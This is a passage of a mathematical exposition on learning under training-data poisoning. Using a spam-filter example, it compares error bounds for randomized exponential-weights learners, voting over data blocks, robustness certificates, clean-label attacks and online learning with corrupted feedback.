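The hard distributions also have nearly random labels. In the newsletter example, even the best filter misclassifies at least 43 per cent of mail. To see what happens when the best filter is good, suppose the ten newsletters make up only a tenth of mail, and the rest is legitimate and trips no test. Each newsletter now has about 10,000 copies in the million messages, so the adversary can alter 1 per cent of one newsletter's copies with 100 changes, a budget of 0.01 per cent. The learner again loses 3.5 percentage points on the newsletters, which is 0.35 points over all mail.

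If the disputed newsletters make up a share q of mail, the adversary controls a fraction dη/q of the copies of its target, and the same calculation gives a forced excess error of about

q × 0.35√(dη/q) = 0.35√(qdη).

The best filter misclassifies slightly less than q/2 of mail, so the loss that poisoning can force shrinks as the best filter improves. Once q is as small as dη, the loss is of order dη, which Hanneke and colleagues proved is the optimal rate when some rule is perfect.

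### Why more data do not help

The most damaging set of biases may change with the sample size, but the single-coin argument about infinitely many sample sizes still applies. The adversary always picks each of the ten biases from the same nine values, so there are only 9^10 possible sets. For every learner, at least one of these sets therefore forces an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

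Chornomaz and colleagues call the resulting theorem "Poisoned Learning Curves". A learning curve shows how the error on one fixed distribution changes as the sample grows. The learner may do better at other sample sizes, but its excess error on that distribution never stays below this level permanently.

Standard lower bounds for clean data are weaker in this respect. To keep a learner's clean excess error at order √(d/n), the biases must move closer to one half as n grows. With 10,000 messages, each newsletter has about 1,000 copies, and a bias within about 1.6 percentage points of one half is hard to distinguish from one half. With a million messages, the bias must be within about 0.16 percentage points to be as hard to distinguish. A large enough clean sample therefore makes any fixed set of biases easy to learn, but an adversary with a fixed budget shifts the apparent bias by the same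 amount at any sample size.

### A finite list for an infinite class

If a spam score can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible cutoffs, and the bound √(η log m) is infinite. But two cutoffs with hardly any mail between them give almost the same filter. The company could therefore keep only 99 cutoffs that divide its mail by score into 100 equal parts. Every possible cutoff would disagree with one of the 99 on at most 1 per cent of mail. Such a shortened list is an ε-cover of H, here with ε = 0.01. The best rule on the list errs on at most ε more of the mail than the best rule in H.

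To choose a cover, the company needs to know how its mail is distributed, and it has to learn this from data that the adversary may have altered. If it used the whole sample, the adversary could always influence which rules were on the list. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore build the cover from a small random subsample T:

1. Draw k messages at random from the first half of the sample and ignore their labels.
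2. Put two rules in the same group if they give the same answers on all k messages, and keep one rule from each group.
3. Run exponential weights on this shorter list, using the second half of the sample to measure training errors.

For cutoffs, k messages with different scores divide the cutoffs into k + 1 groups. For a class of VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of groups to (ek/d)^d when k is larger than d + 1. The logarithm of the list's length is then at most d log(ek/d), even if H is infinite, so the VC dimension replaces log m, up to a logarithmic factor.

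The size of T affects two errors in opposite directions. If T is too small, rules that behave differently on the company's mail as a whole may land in the same group. Two rules that disagree on a fraction ε of mail give the same answers on k random messages with probability (1 − ε)^k, which is at most exp(−εk). Any one pair of rules that disagrees on much more than 1/k of mail will therefore probably differ on at least one of the k messages. Covering all pairs at once multiplies this 1/k threshold by d and a logarithm, and the lemma that Chornomaz and colleagues use bounds the average error of the cover by (13d/k) log(2ek/d).

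If T is too large, it will probably contain an altered message. In that case the two samples may give different lists, and the proof simply assumes that the prediction changes. With k messages from a sample of which a fraction η is corrupt, this happens with probability at most kη. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two errors are equal when

d/k = kη, so k = √(d/η),

and each is then √(dη). Exponential weights on a list of this length adds an error of about the same size. For d = 10 and η = 0.1 per cent, k is 100, and the chance that T contains an altered message is at most 10 per cent.

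We only need T to reveal whether two rules ever disagree. If we also had to use T to estimate every rule's error to within ε, it would need about d/ε² messages. Balancing √(d/k) against kη would then give an error of order (dη)^(1/3), the same rate as running ERM on a subsample.

### The bound and what it is worth

For η < 1/(4d) and n ≥ 1/η, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the excess error under attack is at most

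36√(ηd) log(e/(ηd)).

Their proof omits a factor of two in two places. An adversary can place all its alterations in one half of the sample, where they make up a fraction 2η. The proof mentions this for the second half but then uses the finite-class stability bound with budget η instead of 2η. Its bound on the chance that T contains an altered message omits the same factor. Restoring both factors changes only the constants in those steps, and the rest of the proof is loose enough that the final bound with 36 still holds.

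The theorem establishes the rate, but its numerical bound is rarely useful. The bound is better than random guessing only if ηd is below about one millionth. For the ten-test spam filters, this means the adversary would have to control fewer than about one in 12 million messages.

A direct calculation for the cutoffs gives a much better guarantee than the general theorem. Suppose the company has a million messages with different scores and the adversary may replace 100 of them, so η is 0.01 per cent. The company draws k = 141 messages at random and runs exponential weights on the rest, where the corrupted fraction is at most negligibly above η. The 141 scores divide the company's mail into 142 intervals, and the interval containing the best cutoff holds on average at most 2/142 of the mail, or 1.4 per cent. The probability that the 141 messages include an altered one is also at most 1.4 per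 cent. Choosing among 142 cutoffs with exponential weights adds at most √(2η log 142), or 3.1 points, and sampling adds about 0.2 points. The excess error is therefore at most about 6 points, even though the class is infinite, compared with the general theorem's bound of 368 points for the same problem.

The adversary must not know in advance which messages will form T. If it knew, it could make all 100 of its changes to those 141 messages and determine most of the shortened list.

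The learner is proper when the random numbers are hidden from the adversary, because every rule on the shortened list belongs to H. If the adversary can see the random numbers, the company can compute the probability of each answer over all possible draws of T and apply the threshold rule, but the resulting filter may lie outside H.

### The remaining logarithm

The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of order log(1/(ηd)), and a better choice of k removes part of this. If T is larger by a factor of √(log(1/(ηd))), the error of the cover and the chance of an altered message are both of order

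√(ηd log(1/(ηd))),

and so is the loss from exponential weights. Only the square root of the logarithm then separates the two bounds. At ηd = 0.0001, for example, the logarithm is 9.2 and its square root is 3.0.

The same rate follows from the work of Dagan and Feldman, who had used nearly the same construction in 2020 to make predictions stable when one example changes. Their learner builds a cover from a random share γ/2 of the sample, and then runs exponential weights on the whole sample with privacy parameter γ/4. A changed example lands in the subsample with probability at most γ/2, and it changes the probabilities of the final draw by at most γ/2, so no prediction probability changes by more than γ. To reach an excess error of α with probability at least 1 − β, the learner needs a sample size of order

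d log(1/α)/(γα) + (d + log(1/β))/α².

To tolerate ηn changes to the training data, the learner needs γ = α/(ηn), as in the earlier comparison with subsampling. Substituting this into the first term cancels n and leaves the condition α² ≥ ηd log(1/α), up to a constant. The smallest α that satisfies it is again of order √(ηd log(1/(ηd))).

Dagan and Feldman also proved that a γ-stable learner with average error α ≤ 1/4 needs at least (d − 1)/(8γα) examples, even when some rule is perfect. In their proof, d − 1 rare messages together make up a fraction 4α of the mail, so each has about 4αn/(d − 1) copies in the sample. Reversing the labels on all copies of one rare message must substantially change the learner's prediction for it, but each changed copy can move the prediction probability by at most γ, so the sample must contain on the order of 1/γ copies of each rare message.

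This does not give a lower bound for poisoning, because a defence against poisoning does not require stability under every single change on every possible sample. Substituting γ = α/(ηn) would give an error of at least √(η(d − 1)/8), but learners can reach an error of order dη when some rule is perfect.

Later papers have improved results for related problems. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) builds a cover from a small random fraction of the sample in the same way, as part of a general method for turning learners that need a perfect rule into agnostic ones. In private prediction, one example may change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^ε. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) settled a question that Dagan and Feldman had left open about this setting, reducing the number of examples needed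 to about d/(αε) + d/α², which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Applied to poisoning, this again gives √(ηd) up to logarithmic factors.

Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, removed the logarithms completely for a problem without an adversary. Two learners train on independent samples with the same random numbers, and for any given message they must agree with probability at least 1 − ρ. On finite or countable sets of messages, the optimal sample size is of order

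d/(ρ²α²) + log(1/β)/α².

The trade-off resembles the one in the coin game. To keep the excess error near α, the probability of predicting "spam" must rise from near 0 to near 1 over a range of biases of width about α. A shift of s in the apparent bias therefore changes this probability by about s/α. For d equally common newsletters, the apparent biases in two independent samples differ by about √(d/n), and setting √(d/n)/α equal to ρ gives Zhang's first term. A poisoning adversary shifts the apparent bias by dη, and setting dη/α equal to α gives α = √(dη).

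Zhang's learner avoids a cover by averaging many ERM rules trained on separate blocks of data. Its guarantee assumes both samples are clean, so it does not carry over directly to poisoning. It appears to be an open question whether a learner can reach √(dη) without a logarithmic factor under targeted poisoning.

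## When some hypothesis is perfect: splitting the data and voting

The lower bound of order √(dη) relies on newsletters about which recipients disagree. Hanneke and colleagues proved that if some filter in H labels every message correctly, the best achievable error under targeted poisoning is only of order dη, and they achieved it with a deterministic learner. Ignoring constants, when dη = 0.0001 this error is 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

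### One altered message spoils one block

The learner splits the sample into consecutive blocks of about 1/(7η) examples, trains a rule on each block, and labels a test message by a majority vote of these rules. With a million messages and a budget of 0.1 per cent, there are about 7,000 blocks of 143 messages. Each message belongs to only one block, so the adversary's 1,000 replacements can affect at most about a seventh of the rules.

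In the earlier example of 1,023 equally common newsletters, all legitimate, ERM on one random subsample of 1,000 messages failed 63 per cent of the time. The adversary relabels about 978 copies of one newsletter as spam. When the data is split into blocks instead, these copies lie in at most 978 of them. The other 6,000 or so still vote to let the newsletter through, so the attack always fails.

A bound for any finite class takes three steps. Let k = 1/(7η) be the block size. The realisable bound for k clean examples is (log m + log(1/δ))/k. Averaging over δ between 0 and 1 replaces log(1/δ) with 1, so the rule from a clean block errs on average on at most

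(log m + 1)/k = 7η(log m + 1)

of new messages. The vote is wrong only if at least half of the rules are wrong. The adversary can account for at most a seventh of them, so at least 1/2 − 1/7 = 5/14 must have been wrong before any tampering. By Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c, this happens with probability at most

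(14/5) × 7η(log m + 1) = 19.6 η(log m + 1).

This event depends only on the clean sample and the test message, so the bound covers every allowed attack at once, including one the adversary designs for that message. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. In this calculation, blocks of 1/(4η) examples would reduce the constant from 19.6 to 16.

Dividing η by ten divides this bound by ten, but divides √(η log m) by only 3.2. The table gives the bounds in percentage points for 1,024 filters. The two columns for exponential weights omit sampling terms, which are at most about half a percentage point for a million messages.

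| Budget η | η log m | √(η log m) | Vote over blocks | Exponential weights, any labels | Exponential weights, perfect rule, t = 1/(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.07 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

At the larger budget, the vote's bound is worse than that of exponential weights, 1.41√(η log m), because its larger constant outweighs its better rate. The vote's bound is smaller only for budgets under about 0.06 per cent.

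The last column shows that exponential weights can also take advantage of a perfect rule. An adversary can multiply the probability of any rule by at most exp(2tη), so it can multiply the probability of a wrong answer by at most the same factor. When some rule is perfect, the clean error is at most (log m)/t plus the sampling term, and the attacked error is therefore at most

exp(2tη) × ( (log m)/t + sampling term ).

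The part that depends on η is smallest at t = 1/(2η), where it is 2eη log m, or about 5.4η log m. For a budget of 0.1 per cent, this gives t = 500, whereas the balance for arbitrary labels gave about 100. This setting is risky for the company if no filter is perfect, because when two filters tie, the adversary can raise the probability of choosing the wrong one from 50 to 73 per cent.

The vote needs only a method for finding a rule that fits each block, so the company could use it with 40 tests, where exponential weights would be far too slow. It also extends to infinite classes without an extra logarithm.

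### The rate dη for classes of any size

For an infinite class, Hanneke and colleagues train each block with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. To label a test message, the algorithm lists every way the rules in H can label the training messages and the test message together. It draws an edge between two labellings if they differ on exactly one message, and directs each edge so that at most d edges lead away from any labelling. If the training labels allow both labels for the test message, an edge joins the two remaining labellings, and the algorithm predicts the test message's label in the labelling that the edge points to.

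Given k training messages and one test message, each of the k + 1 messages is equally likely to be the test message. At most d of these choices produce a wrong prediction, so the average error is at most d/(k + 1). Hanneke and colleagues show that the error after voting over blocks is at most six times the error of a single block, which gives an attacked error of at most 42ηd. Using the count from the finite case would lower this bound to 19.6ηd if the blocks divided the sample evenly.

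The proof that no learner can improve on an error of order dη uses rare messages. Suppose ten newsletters each make up 0.09 per cent of mail, each trips a different one of the ten tests, and the rest of the mail is legitimate and trips none. A million messages contain about 900 copies of each newsletter. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 per cent can label every copy of the target newsletter "legitimate", whatever its true label. The sample then contains no information about that label. If ten fair coin tosses set the true labels, the learner is wrong half the time, so it errs on 0.45 per cent of all mail, or about dη/2.

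Randomization would not help the learner here. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for small dη, the attacked error is at least ηd/32 for every class they call non-trivial, which includes every class with three or more rules. They leave open how far the gap between the constants 1/32 and 42 can be closed.

### Why this vote can do without randomness

When some rule is perfect, most blocks produce rules that are right about most messages. The vote is therefore lopsided on a typical message, and the adversary can find few messages where it is close. The proof that an adversary can make any deterministic learner fail used a coin for which the learner's answer was evenly balanced, and no such coin exists when every label follows from one rule.

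When labels are noisy, the vote can again be close. Suppose the company has only one newsletter and each copy is labeled by a fair coin toss. The majority label in each block of 143 copies is then also a fair coin toss. Among 7,000 blocks, one side typically leads by about 84 votes, and about 470 blocks on each side have a majority that changing a single label would reverse. The adversary may change 1,000 labels, and it can reverse a lead of 84 by changing 43.

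Voting over blocks still gives a weaker guarantee in the agnostic case. One could treat every message that the best rule gets wrong as if the adversary had altered it, but the bound would then grow like d × (best error + η). Hanneke and colleagues avoid multiplying the best error by d by training each block with a variant of the one-inclusion algorithm that tolerates noise. The attacked error is then at most

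6C × (best error) + 42Cηd,

where C is a constant of at least 1 that they do not compute. If the best filter errs on 3 per cent of mail, this guarantee cannot be lower than 18 per cent even when η is tiny, and once the best error reaches 8.3 per cent, it is no better than a coin toss. The coin game shows that deterministic learners cannot avoid such a factor completely, whereas the randomised learners of Chornomaz and colleagues do.

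### When the final filter must belong to the list

The vote is an improper learner, meaning its output may lie outside the hypothesis class. If each of three filters has a different single test switched on, their majority vote blocks only messages that trip at least two of the three tests, and no single filter can do that, whatever its switch settings.

Hanneke and colleagues give a proper version of the method for halfspaces, which classify a message by whether a weighted sum of its features exceeds a cutoff. It works because a single halfspace can always reproduce the majority vote of many halfspaces on every message where few enough of them dissent, which for halfspaces of VC dimension d means fewer than 1 in d. This property is called a finite projection number, and not every class has it.

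The drawback is a larger error bound, 20ηd³. An adversary can now spoil a prediction by swaying only a share of voters of order 1/d, so the learner uses about d times as many blocks, each containing 1/(5dη) examples. Each block trains a support vector machine, which picks the halfspace with the widest gap between the two classes and has an error of at most d divided by the number of examples, or 5d²η. Markov's inequality then multiplies this by 4d, because a much smaller share of wrong votes is enough to cause a mistake. For d = 10, the bound is better than guessing only if the adversary controls fewer than 25 messages in a million. Hanneke and colleagues do not know whether a proper learner's error must exceed order dη.

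### Reading a certificate from the vote

The margin of the vote also shows how much tampering each prediction can withstand. Suppose 6,000 blocks vote to let a message through and 1,000 vote to block it. One altered message can change one vote, which reduces the lead of 5,000 by two. So 2,499 alterations cannot reverse the result. In general, the number is

(votes for − votes against)/2 − 1.

Such a number is called a certificate. The company computes it from the data it received, without knowing whether anyone has tampered with them. If the adversary made at most 2,499 changes, the clean data would have led to the same prediction. Finding the largest number of changes a prediction can withstand would generally mean searching through every possible altered sample, but the vote gives a safe underestimate without extra computation.

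An adversary cannot make a certificate false, but it can shrink certificates by changing votes. Even after the adversary has spent its whole budget, a prediction is correct and keeps a certificate for the full budget if at most 1/2 − 1/7 − 1/7 = 3/14 of the blocks were wrong on the clean data. Applying Markov's inequality as before shows that, for 1,024 filters, this condition fails for at most 26 per cent of messages at a budget of 0.1 per cent and at most 2.6 per cent at a budget of 0.01 per cent.

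Gao and colleagues had already combined learning guarantees with certificates in 2021. They built on a voting method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi had designed for practical use and that others later measured on image data. In Gao and colleagues' setting, the adversary controls a share of the sample that goes to zero as n grows. If the budget is √n messages, for example, the learner can use n^(3/4) blocks of n^(1/4) messages, and both the share of spoiled blocks and the error of each clean block go to zero. They also proved that no learner can drive the error to zero for halfspaces in general when the adversary controls a fixed share of the data. The rate dη of Hanneke and colleagues gives the error that remains in that case.

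Gao and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data. The methods that were more accurate on clean data, such as convolutional networks, tended to be easier to poison. They suggest that when a model fits its training data closely, poisoning can more easily cause an error on one particular case. Two common remedies for overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large weights, did not help.

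### A stable prediction can be wrong

A spam filter that lets every message through can be certified as stable under any number of changes to the training data, even though it is wrong about every spam message. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to distinguish certificates of stability from certificates of correctness. The learner in that paper outputs a number with each prediction, and the prediction is guaranteed to be correct if some rule in H is perfect and the adversary changed no more than that share of the data.

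A rule that was perfect on the clean sample makes at most ηn mistakes on the altered one. So if every rule with at most ηn mistakes on the received data gives a test message the same label, that label is correct. Suppose the best filter that lets a test message through makes 40 mistakes on the received data, and the best filter that blocks it makes 1,500. If the adversary changed fewer than 1,500 messages, the perfect filter must let the message through, so the message is legitimate. The learner can find both numbers by running ERM twice with many copies of the test message added to the data, labeled legitimate in one run and spam in the other.

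The two certificates can differ greatly. In the example with 1,023 newsletters, all 7,000 blocks vote to let a given newsletter through, so the vote certifies stability against 3,499 changes. Only one filter blocks that newsletter, and it makes about 978 mistakes, so the method of Balcan and colleagues certifies correctness only against about 977 changes. Suppose the newsletter is really spam and the adversary has relabelled all 978 copies as legitimate. The company receives the same data, so the vote still lets the newsletter through with a certificate for 3,499 changes. That certificate is valid because the vote would have made the same mistake on the clean data, where 978 copies are too few to change the majority vote of 7,000 blocks.

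Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can certify correctness for more messages than theirs does, because when two rules that make few enough mistakes disagree on a message, either could be the true one. The guarantee is weaker when no rule is perfect, because the adversary can then cause a confident mistake, but only on a message that every rule with low error also gets wrong.

### Correctly labelled additions

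An adversary may be unable to falsify labels, for example because the company's staff check them, but it can still choose which correctly labelled messages to add. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary that knows the test case and may add any number of correctly labelled examples.

Whether this attack works can depend on how the learner chooses among rules that fit the data. Suppose a filter blocks all messages whose score lies in some interval, and no mail is actually spam. If the learner picks the longest interval containing no legitimate training message, an adversary can get almost any message blocked by adding legitimate messages everywhere except around its score, until the gap containing it is the longest. A learner that picks the shortest interval containing all known spam is safe, because additional correct examples can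 only bring its interval closer to the true one.

For some classes, no way of choosing a hypothesis is safe. Blum and colleagues place all the training points on the circle where the boundary of the true linear rule cuts a sphere, and label them all 1. The adversary adds points labelled 0 from a second circle on the sphere that touches the first only at the test point. These labels are correct because the rest of the second circle lies on the other side of the true boundary. By symmetry, the learner cannot tell which circle contains the genuine data, so it mislabels the test point half the time, however large the sample.

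If the adversary may add at most b examples, voting works again. Blum and colleagues split the data into 10b + 1 blocks and learn a rule from each. A wrong vote requires at least 5b + 1 wrong rules, and the additions can account for at most b of them. For an error of ε, this takes about db/ε examples up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. Setting b = ηn gives an error of about dη, so for the worst classes, a limited number of correctly labeled additions can do about as much harm as the same number of arbitrary replacements.

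Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, studied a still weaker adversary, which adds correctly labelled examples after seeing the sample but does not know the test case. These additions are nearly harmless to ERM, because a rule that fits all the data also fits the clean part, so in a finite class its average error is still at most (log m + 1)/n. In a class of VC dimension d, the corresponding bound is of order (d/n) log(n/d). Several learners that vote over large subsamples achieve the better rate d/n on clean data, but Larsen and colleagues showed that the additions can remove this advantage.

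In their construction, all mail is legitimate and comes in about n/log(n/d) equally common types, enough that at least half the time the sample misses d of them. H contains a rule that blocks nothing and, for every set of d types, a rule that blocks exactly that set. Each set also has its own marker message, which never occurs in ordinary mail and which every rule lets through. The attack works as follows:

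1. The adversary finds d types that are missing from the sample and adds a few copies of the marker for that set.
2. A subsample that includes the marker contains no messages of the missing types, so the rule that blocks those types fits it perfectly.
3. The ERM method that trains the voters is free to choose any rule that fits, and it chooses this one whenever it sees the marker.
4. Most subsamples include the marker, so the majority blocks all d types and errs on a share of mail of order (d/n) log(n/d).

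Voting normally works because rules from different subsamples make different mistakes, but here the marker causes them all to make the same one. The ERM method in step 3 is contrived, but Larsen and colleagues get the same result for one that picks at random among the rules that fit, after adding a thousand near-copies of every blocking rule to H. If each subsample has s examples, the adversary needs to add 2n/s messages, or about six when the data is split into thirds.

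An adversary limited to ηn additions cannot carry out this attack on the blocks of Hanneke and colleagues, because with s = 1/(7η) it would take 14ηn. The damage is also small in absolute terms. With d = 10 and a million messages, the logarithm is 11.5, so the error rises from the order of 0.001 per cent to the order of 0.01 per cent. The error can be much larger when the one-inclusion graph algorithm trains on the whole sample. Larsen and colleagues raise it to 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1 by doubling the size of the sample.

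They asked whether some other learner could keep the rate d/n. Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, reports that Mehrotra has since answered no. For every d of at least 2, some class forces an error of order (d/n) log(n/d) on every learner, so the extra log factor is not specific to voting. Johny also proves that a learner is immune if adding correct data can only shrink the set of messages it gets wrong.

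The company's single-pass method, which turns on every test that never returns yes on a legitimate message, is a learner of this kind. When some filter is perfect, the method's filter catches all spam but sometimes blocks legitimate mail, and additional legitimate messages can only switch off tests that should have been off. But a single false label can make the filter useless. If a spam message that trips all ten tests is labelled "legitimate", the method switches off all ten, and the filter lets everything through. If the company instead trains this filter on separate blocks and takes a vote, that message corrupts only one of the 7,000 voters.

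## Online learning with corrupted rounds

A spam filter receives a new label whenever a recipient moves a message into or out of the junk folder, and it can use that label to improve its next decision. The standard model for this is prediction with expert advice. In each of T rounds, the learner assigns probabilities to the m hypotheses and draws one according to those probabilities. It then sees the loss of every hypothesis, a number between 0 and 1. In spam filtering, a hypothesis has loss 1 if it misclassifies that round's message and 0 otherwise.

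In this model, an adversary may choose each round's losses after seeing all the earlier rounds, but it cannot see the learner's next random draw. Population error is undefined because messages need not be random draws from a distribution D. The performance measure is therefore regret, which is the learner's expected total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single hypothesis over all T rounds.

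Learners need randomness in this game too. Follow the leader, the online version of ERM, picks the hypothesis with the lowest total loss so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that this learner, like any deterministic one, can be wrong in every round. If two filters disagree about a newsletter, the adversary can work out which one the learner will use and give the newsletter the opposite label. If this happens in each of T rounds, the learner makes T mistakes, while the better filter makes at most T/2.

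### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge draws hypothesis h with probability proportional to exp(−a K(h)), where K(h) is the total loss of h so far and a is the step size. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed it in the 1990s, as did Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives a short proof of its regret bound.

Let W_s be the sum of the m weights exp(−a K(h)) after s rounds, so that W_0 = m. At the end, W_T is at least the weight of the best hypothesis, and therefore

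log(W_T / W_0) ≥ −a × (lowest total loss) − log m.

In each round, W_s / W_(s−1) is the average of exp(−a × loss) over the learner's draw. By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of this average is at most −a × (expected loss) + a²/8. Adding up the T rounds gives

log(W_T / W_0) ≤ −a × (learner's expected total loss) + a²T/8.

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by a,

regret ≤ (log m)/a + aT/8.

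The step size a = √(8 log m / T) minimizes the right side, which becomes √(T log m / 2). With 1,024 filters and a million messages, a is 0.0074 and Hedge makes at most 1,862 more mistakes than the best filter, or 0.19 per cent of all messages. The bound per message is √(log m / (2T)), exactly the average bound for ERM on clean random data, although here an adversary may have chosen every message.

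This step size requires knowing T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that a learner who instead uses √(4 log m / s) in round s has regret at most √(T log m) for every T. Not knowing T raises the bound by a factor of only √2.

### False reports in some of the rounds

Now suppose that an adversary controls some of the recipients and the learner sees false losses in ηT rounds. We still want the learner to make few mistakes, as measured by the true labels.

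Hedge's bound holds for any losses at all, so it holds for the ones the learner saw. In a corrupted round, the learner's loss minus the loss of any fixed hypothesis lies between −1 and 1, whether we use the true losses or the false ones. Switching from false to true losses therefore changes this difference by at most 2, and in the other rounds it changes nothing. So

regret on true losses ≤ √(T log m / 2) + 2ηT.

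*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) states this step for a total corruption C, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any hypothesis's loss. With 1,000 false reports in a million, the second term is 2,000 mistakes, or 0.2 per cent of messages. If the company had 40 tests instead of ten, it would have about a trillion filters; the first term would double and the second would stay at 2,000. The number of hypotheses does not multiply η here or in ERM against an untargeted adversary.

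In targeted poisoning, the adversary has its full budget for each possible test case. The online game has only one sequence of reports, so an adversary that uses its 1,000 false reports on one newsletter has none left for the others. It can also save them to make the learner get one particular later decision wrong, but that adds only one mistake in a million rounds.

A low regret is therefore compatible with an adversary who gets exactly the message it cares about blocked.

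### The step size for regret and the step size for poisoning

After n rounds, the total loss of h is n times its training error L_S(h) on those n messages. Hedge's weights are then exp(−an L_S(h)), so Hedge is exponential weights with t = an. The usual step size, √(8 log m / n), gives

t = √(8n log m).

Setting t = √(log m / η) balances accuracy and stability against targeted poisoning. This value equals the t tuned for low regret only when η = 1/(8n), a budget of one eighth of a message. If the adversary can alter even one message, the t tuned for low regret is larger.

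The table compares three values of t for 1,024 filters and a million messages. The last column is for the case where the filters that would block a message start with the same total weight as those that would let it through, and each altered message changes the log-odds by 2t/n, the largest possible amount.

| Purpose of the setting | t | Largest loss of training accuracy, (log m)/t | Altered messages needed to raise a probability from 50% to 99% |
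|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning of 0.1% | 83 | 8.3 points | 27,600 |
| Low regret | 7,447 | 0.09 points | 309 |
| Differential privacy with ε = 1 | 500,000 | 0.001 points | 5 |

At the regret setting, an adversary with the full 1,000 messages can raise the probability of a wrong answer from 0.06 per cent to 99.94 per cent. In the coin game with a fair coin, 10,000 tosses and a budget of 1 per cent, the learner errs about 94 per cent of the time at this setting, which is hardly better than the 98 per cent for the full majority vote. At the poisoning setting, t = 8.3, it errs about 54 per cent of the time.

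As with ERM, more data make the problem worse, because the number of altered messages needed for a given effect grows only in proportion to √n. The company could run Hedge with the smaller step size for t = 83, but this would raise the regret bound from 1,862 mistakes to about 83,000.

### Following a perturbed leader

Follow the leader fails because the adversary can predict its choices. In the 1950s, James Hannan proposed adding noise as a remedy. The learner subtracts a random bonus from each hypothesis's total loss and follows the hypothesis with the lowest result. *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) revived and extended this method.

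Kalai and Vempala's argument shows what the noise does. Suppose that the losses are fixed in advance, and that the learner draws the bonuses once from an exponential distribution with mean b. In a round where the leader stays the same, the learner's loss equals the increase in the leader's adjusted total. Each change of leader costs at most one extra mistake. The exponential distribution has no memory: however large a bonus the leader needed to get ahead, the amount by which it exceeds that threshold again has mean b. A leader that suffers a loss of c is therefore overtaken with probability at most c/b, so the expected number of changes is at most the learner's expected loss divided by b. The bonuses themselves can mislead the learner by at most b log m on average, which gives

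(1 − 1/b) × (learner's expected loss) ≤ (lowest total loss) + b log m.

With larger bonuses, the leader changes less often, but worse hypotheses can lead. Taking b = √(T / log m) balances the two effects and gives regret of order √(T log m). For a million messages and 1,024 filters, the average bonus is about 380 mistakes. A targeted adversary who makes 1,000 alterations can change the gap between two filters by 2,000 mistakes, more than five times the average bonus.

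Other noise distributions also work, and one of them reproduces Hedge exactly. Gumbel noise, which earlier gave a proper learner under visible randomness, is g = −log E, where E is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. The learner picks the hypothesis with the smallest

K(h) + (log E_h)/a,

which is also the one with the smallest E_h exp(a K(h)). This second quantity is the waiting time of an alarm clock that rings at rate w_h = exp(−a K(h)). If W is the sum of all the rates, the probability that clock h rings first is

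∫ w_h exp(−W s) ds = w_h / W,

where the integral runs over all times s from zero. These are Hedge's probabilities. *Move from Perturbed scheme to exponential weighting average* (2015) reaches the same result by comparing two hypotheses at a time, using the fact that the difference of two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution.

The perturbed version can be much faster when H is large, because the learner can sometimes add noise to the data and run ERM once instead of drawing a separate bonus for each filter. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, proved that this works when the messages are independent draws from an unknown distribution and an adversary chooses the losses. Before each prediction, their learner draws a Gaussian number for every past message and uses it to shift the relative cost of the two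 verdicts on that message. A single ERM call then picks the filter. The regret is of order √(T log m) times log² T, and for infinite classes the VC dimension replaces log m, up to logarithmic factors. However, the noise can shift the comparison between two filters by at most order √(T log T), so an adversary who controls a fixed share of the messages can still outweigh it in a long enough sequence.

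### Stability against one more round

Abernethy, Jung and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning via the Differential Privacy Lens*, derive regret bounds directly from a privacy-like condition. A learner has one-step differential stability at level ε if, for any set of hypotheses, its probability before seeing the latest losses is at most e^ε times its probability afterwards. They compare the learner with an imaginary one that may see each round's losses before it draws. For ε ≤ 1,

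regret ≤ 2ε × (lowest total loss) + 3 × (regret of the imaginary learner).

In each round, stability implies that the real learner's expected loss is at most e^ε times the imaginary learner's. Summed over rounds, the real learner's expected loss is therefore at most e^ε × (lowest total loss + regret of the imaginary learner). The result follows because e^ε is at most 1 + 2ε, and also at most 3, when ε ≤ 1. The general lemma has one more term, for learners that satisfy the stability condition only up to a small probability δ.

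For Hedge, one more round multiplies any weight by a factor between exp(−a) and 1, so ε = a. The imaginary version of Hedge has regret at most (log m)/a, by the earlier proof with Jensen's inequality in place of Hoeffding's lemma. Hedge's regret is therefore at most

2a × (lowest total loss) + 3(log m)/a.

This bound depends on the number of mistakes the best hypothesis makes, not the number of rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a version with better constants, √(2K* log m) + log m, where K* is the lowest total loss. If the best filter makes only 1,000 mistakes in a million messages, Hedge makes at most 125 more than that filter, compared with 1,862 more under the general bound. But this guarantee uses a step size of 0.11, so when filters tie, altering 21 messages is enough to raise a probability from 50 to 99 per cent.

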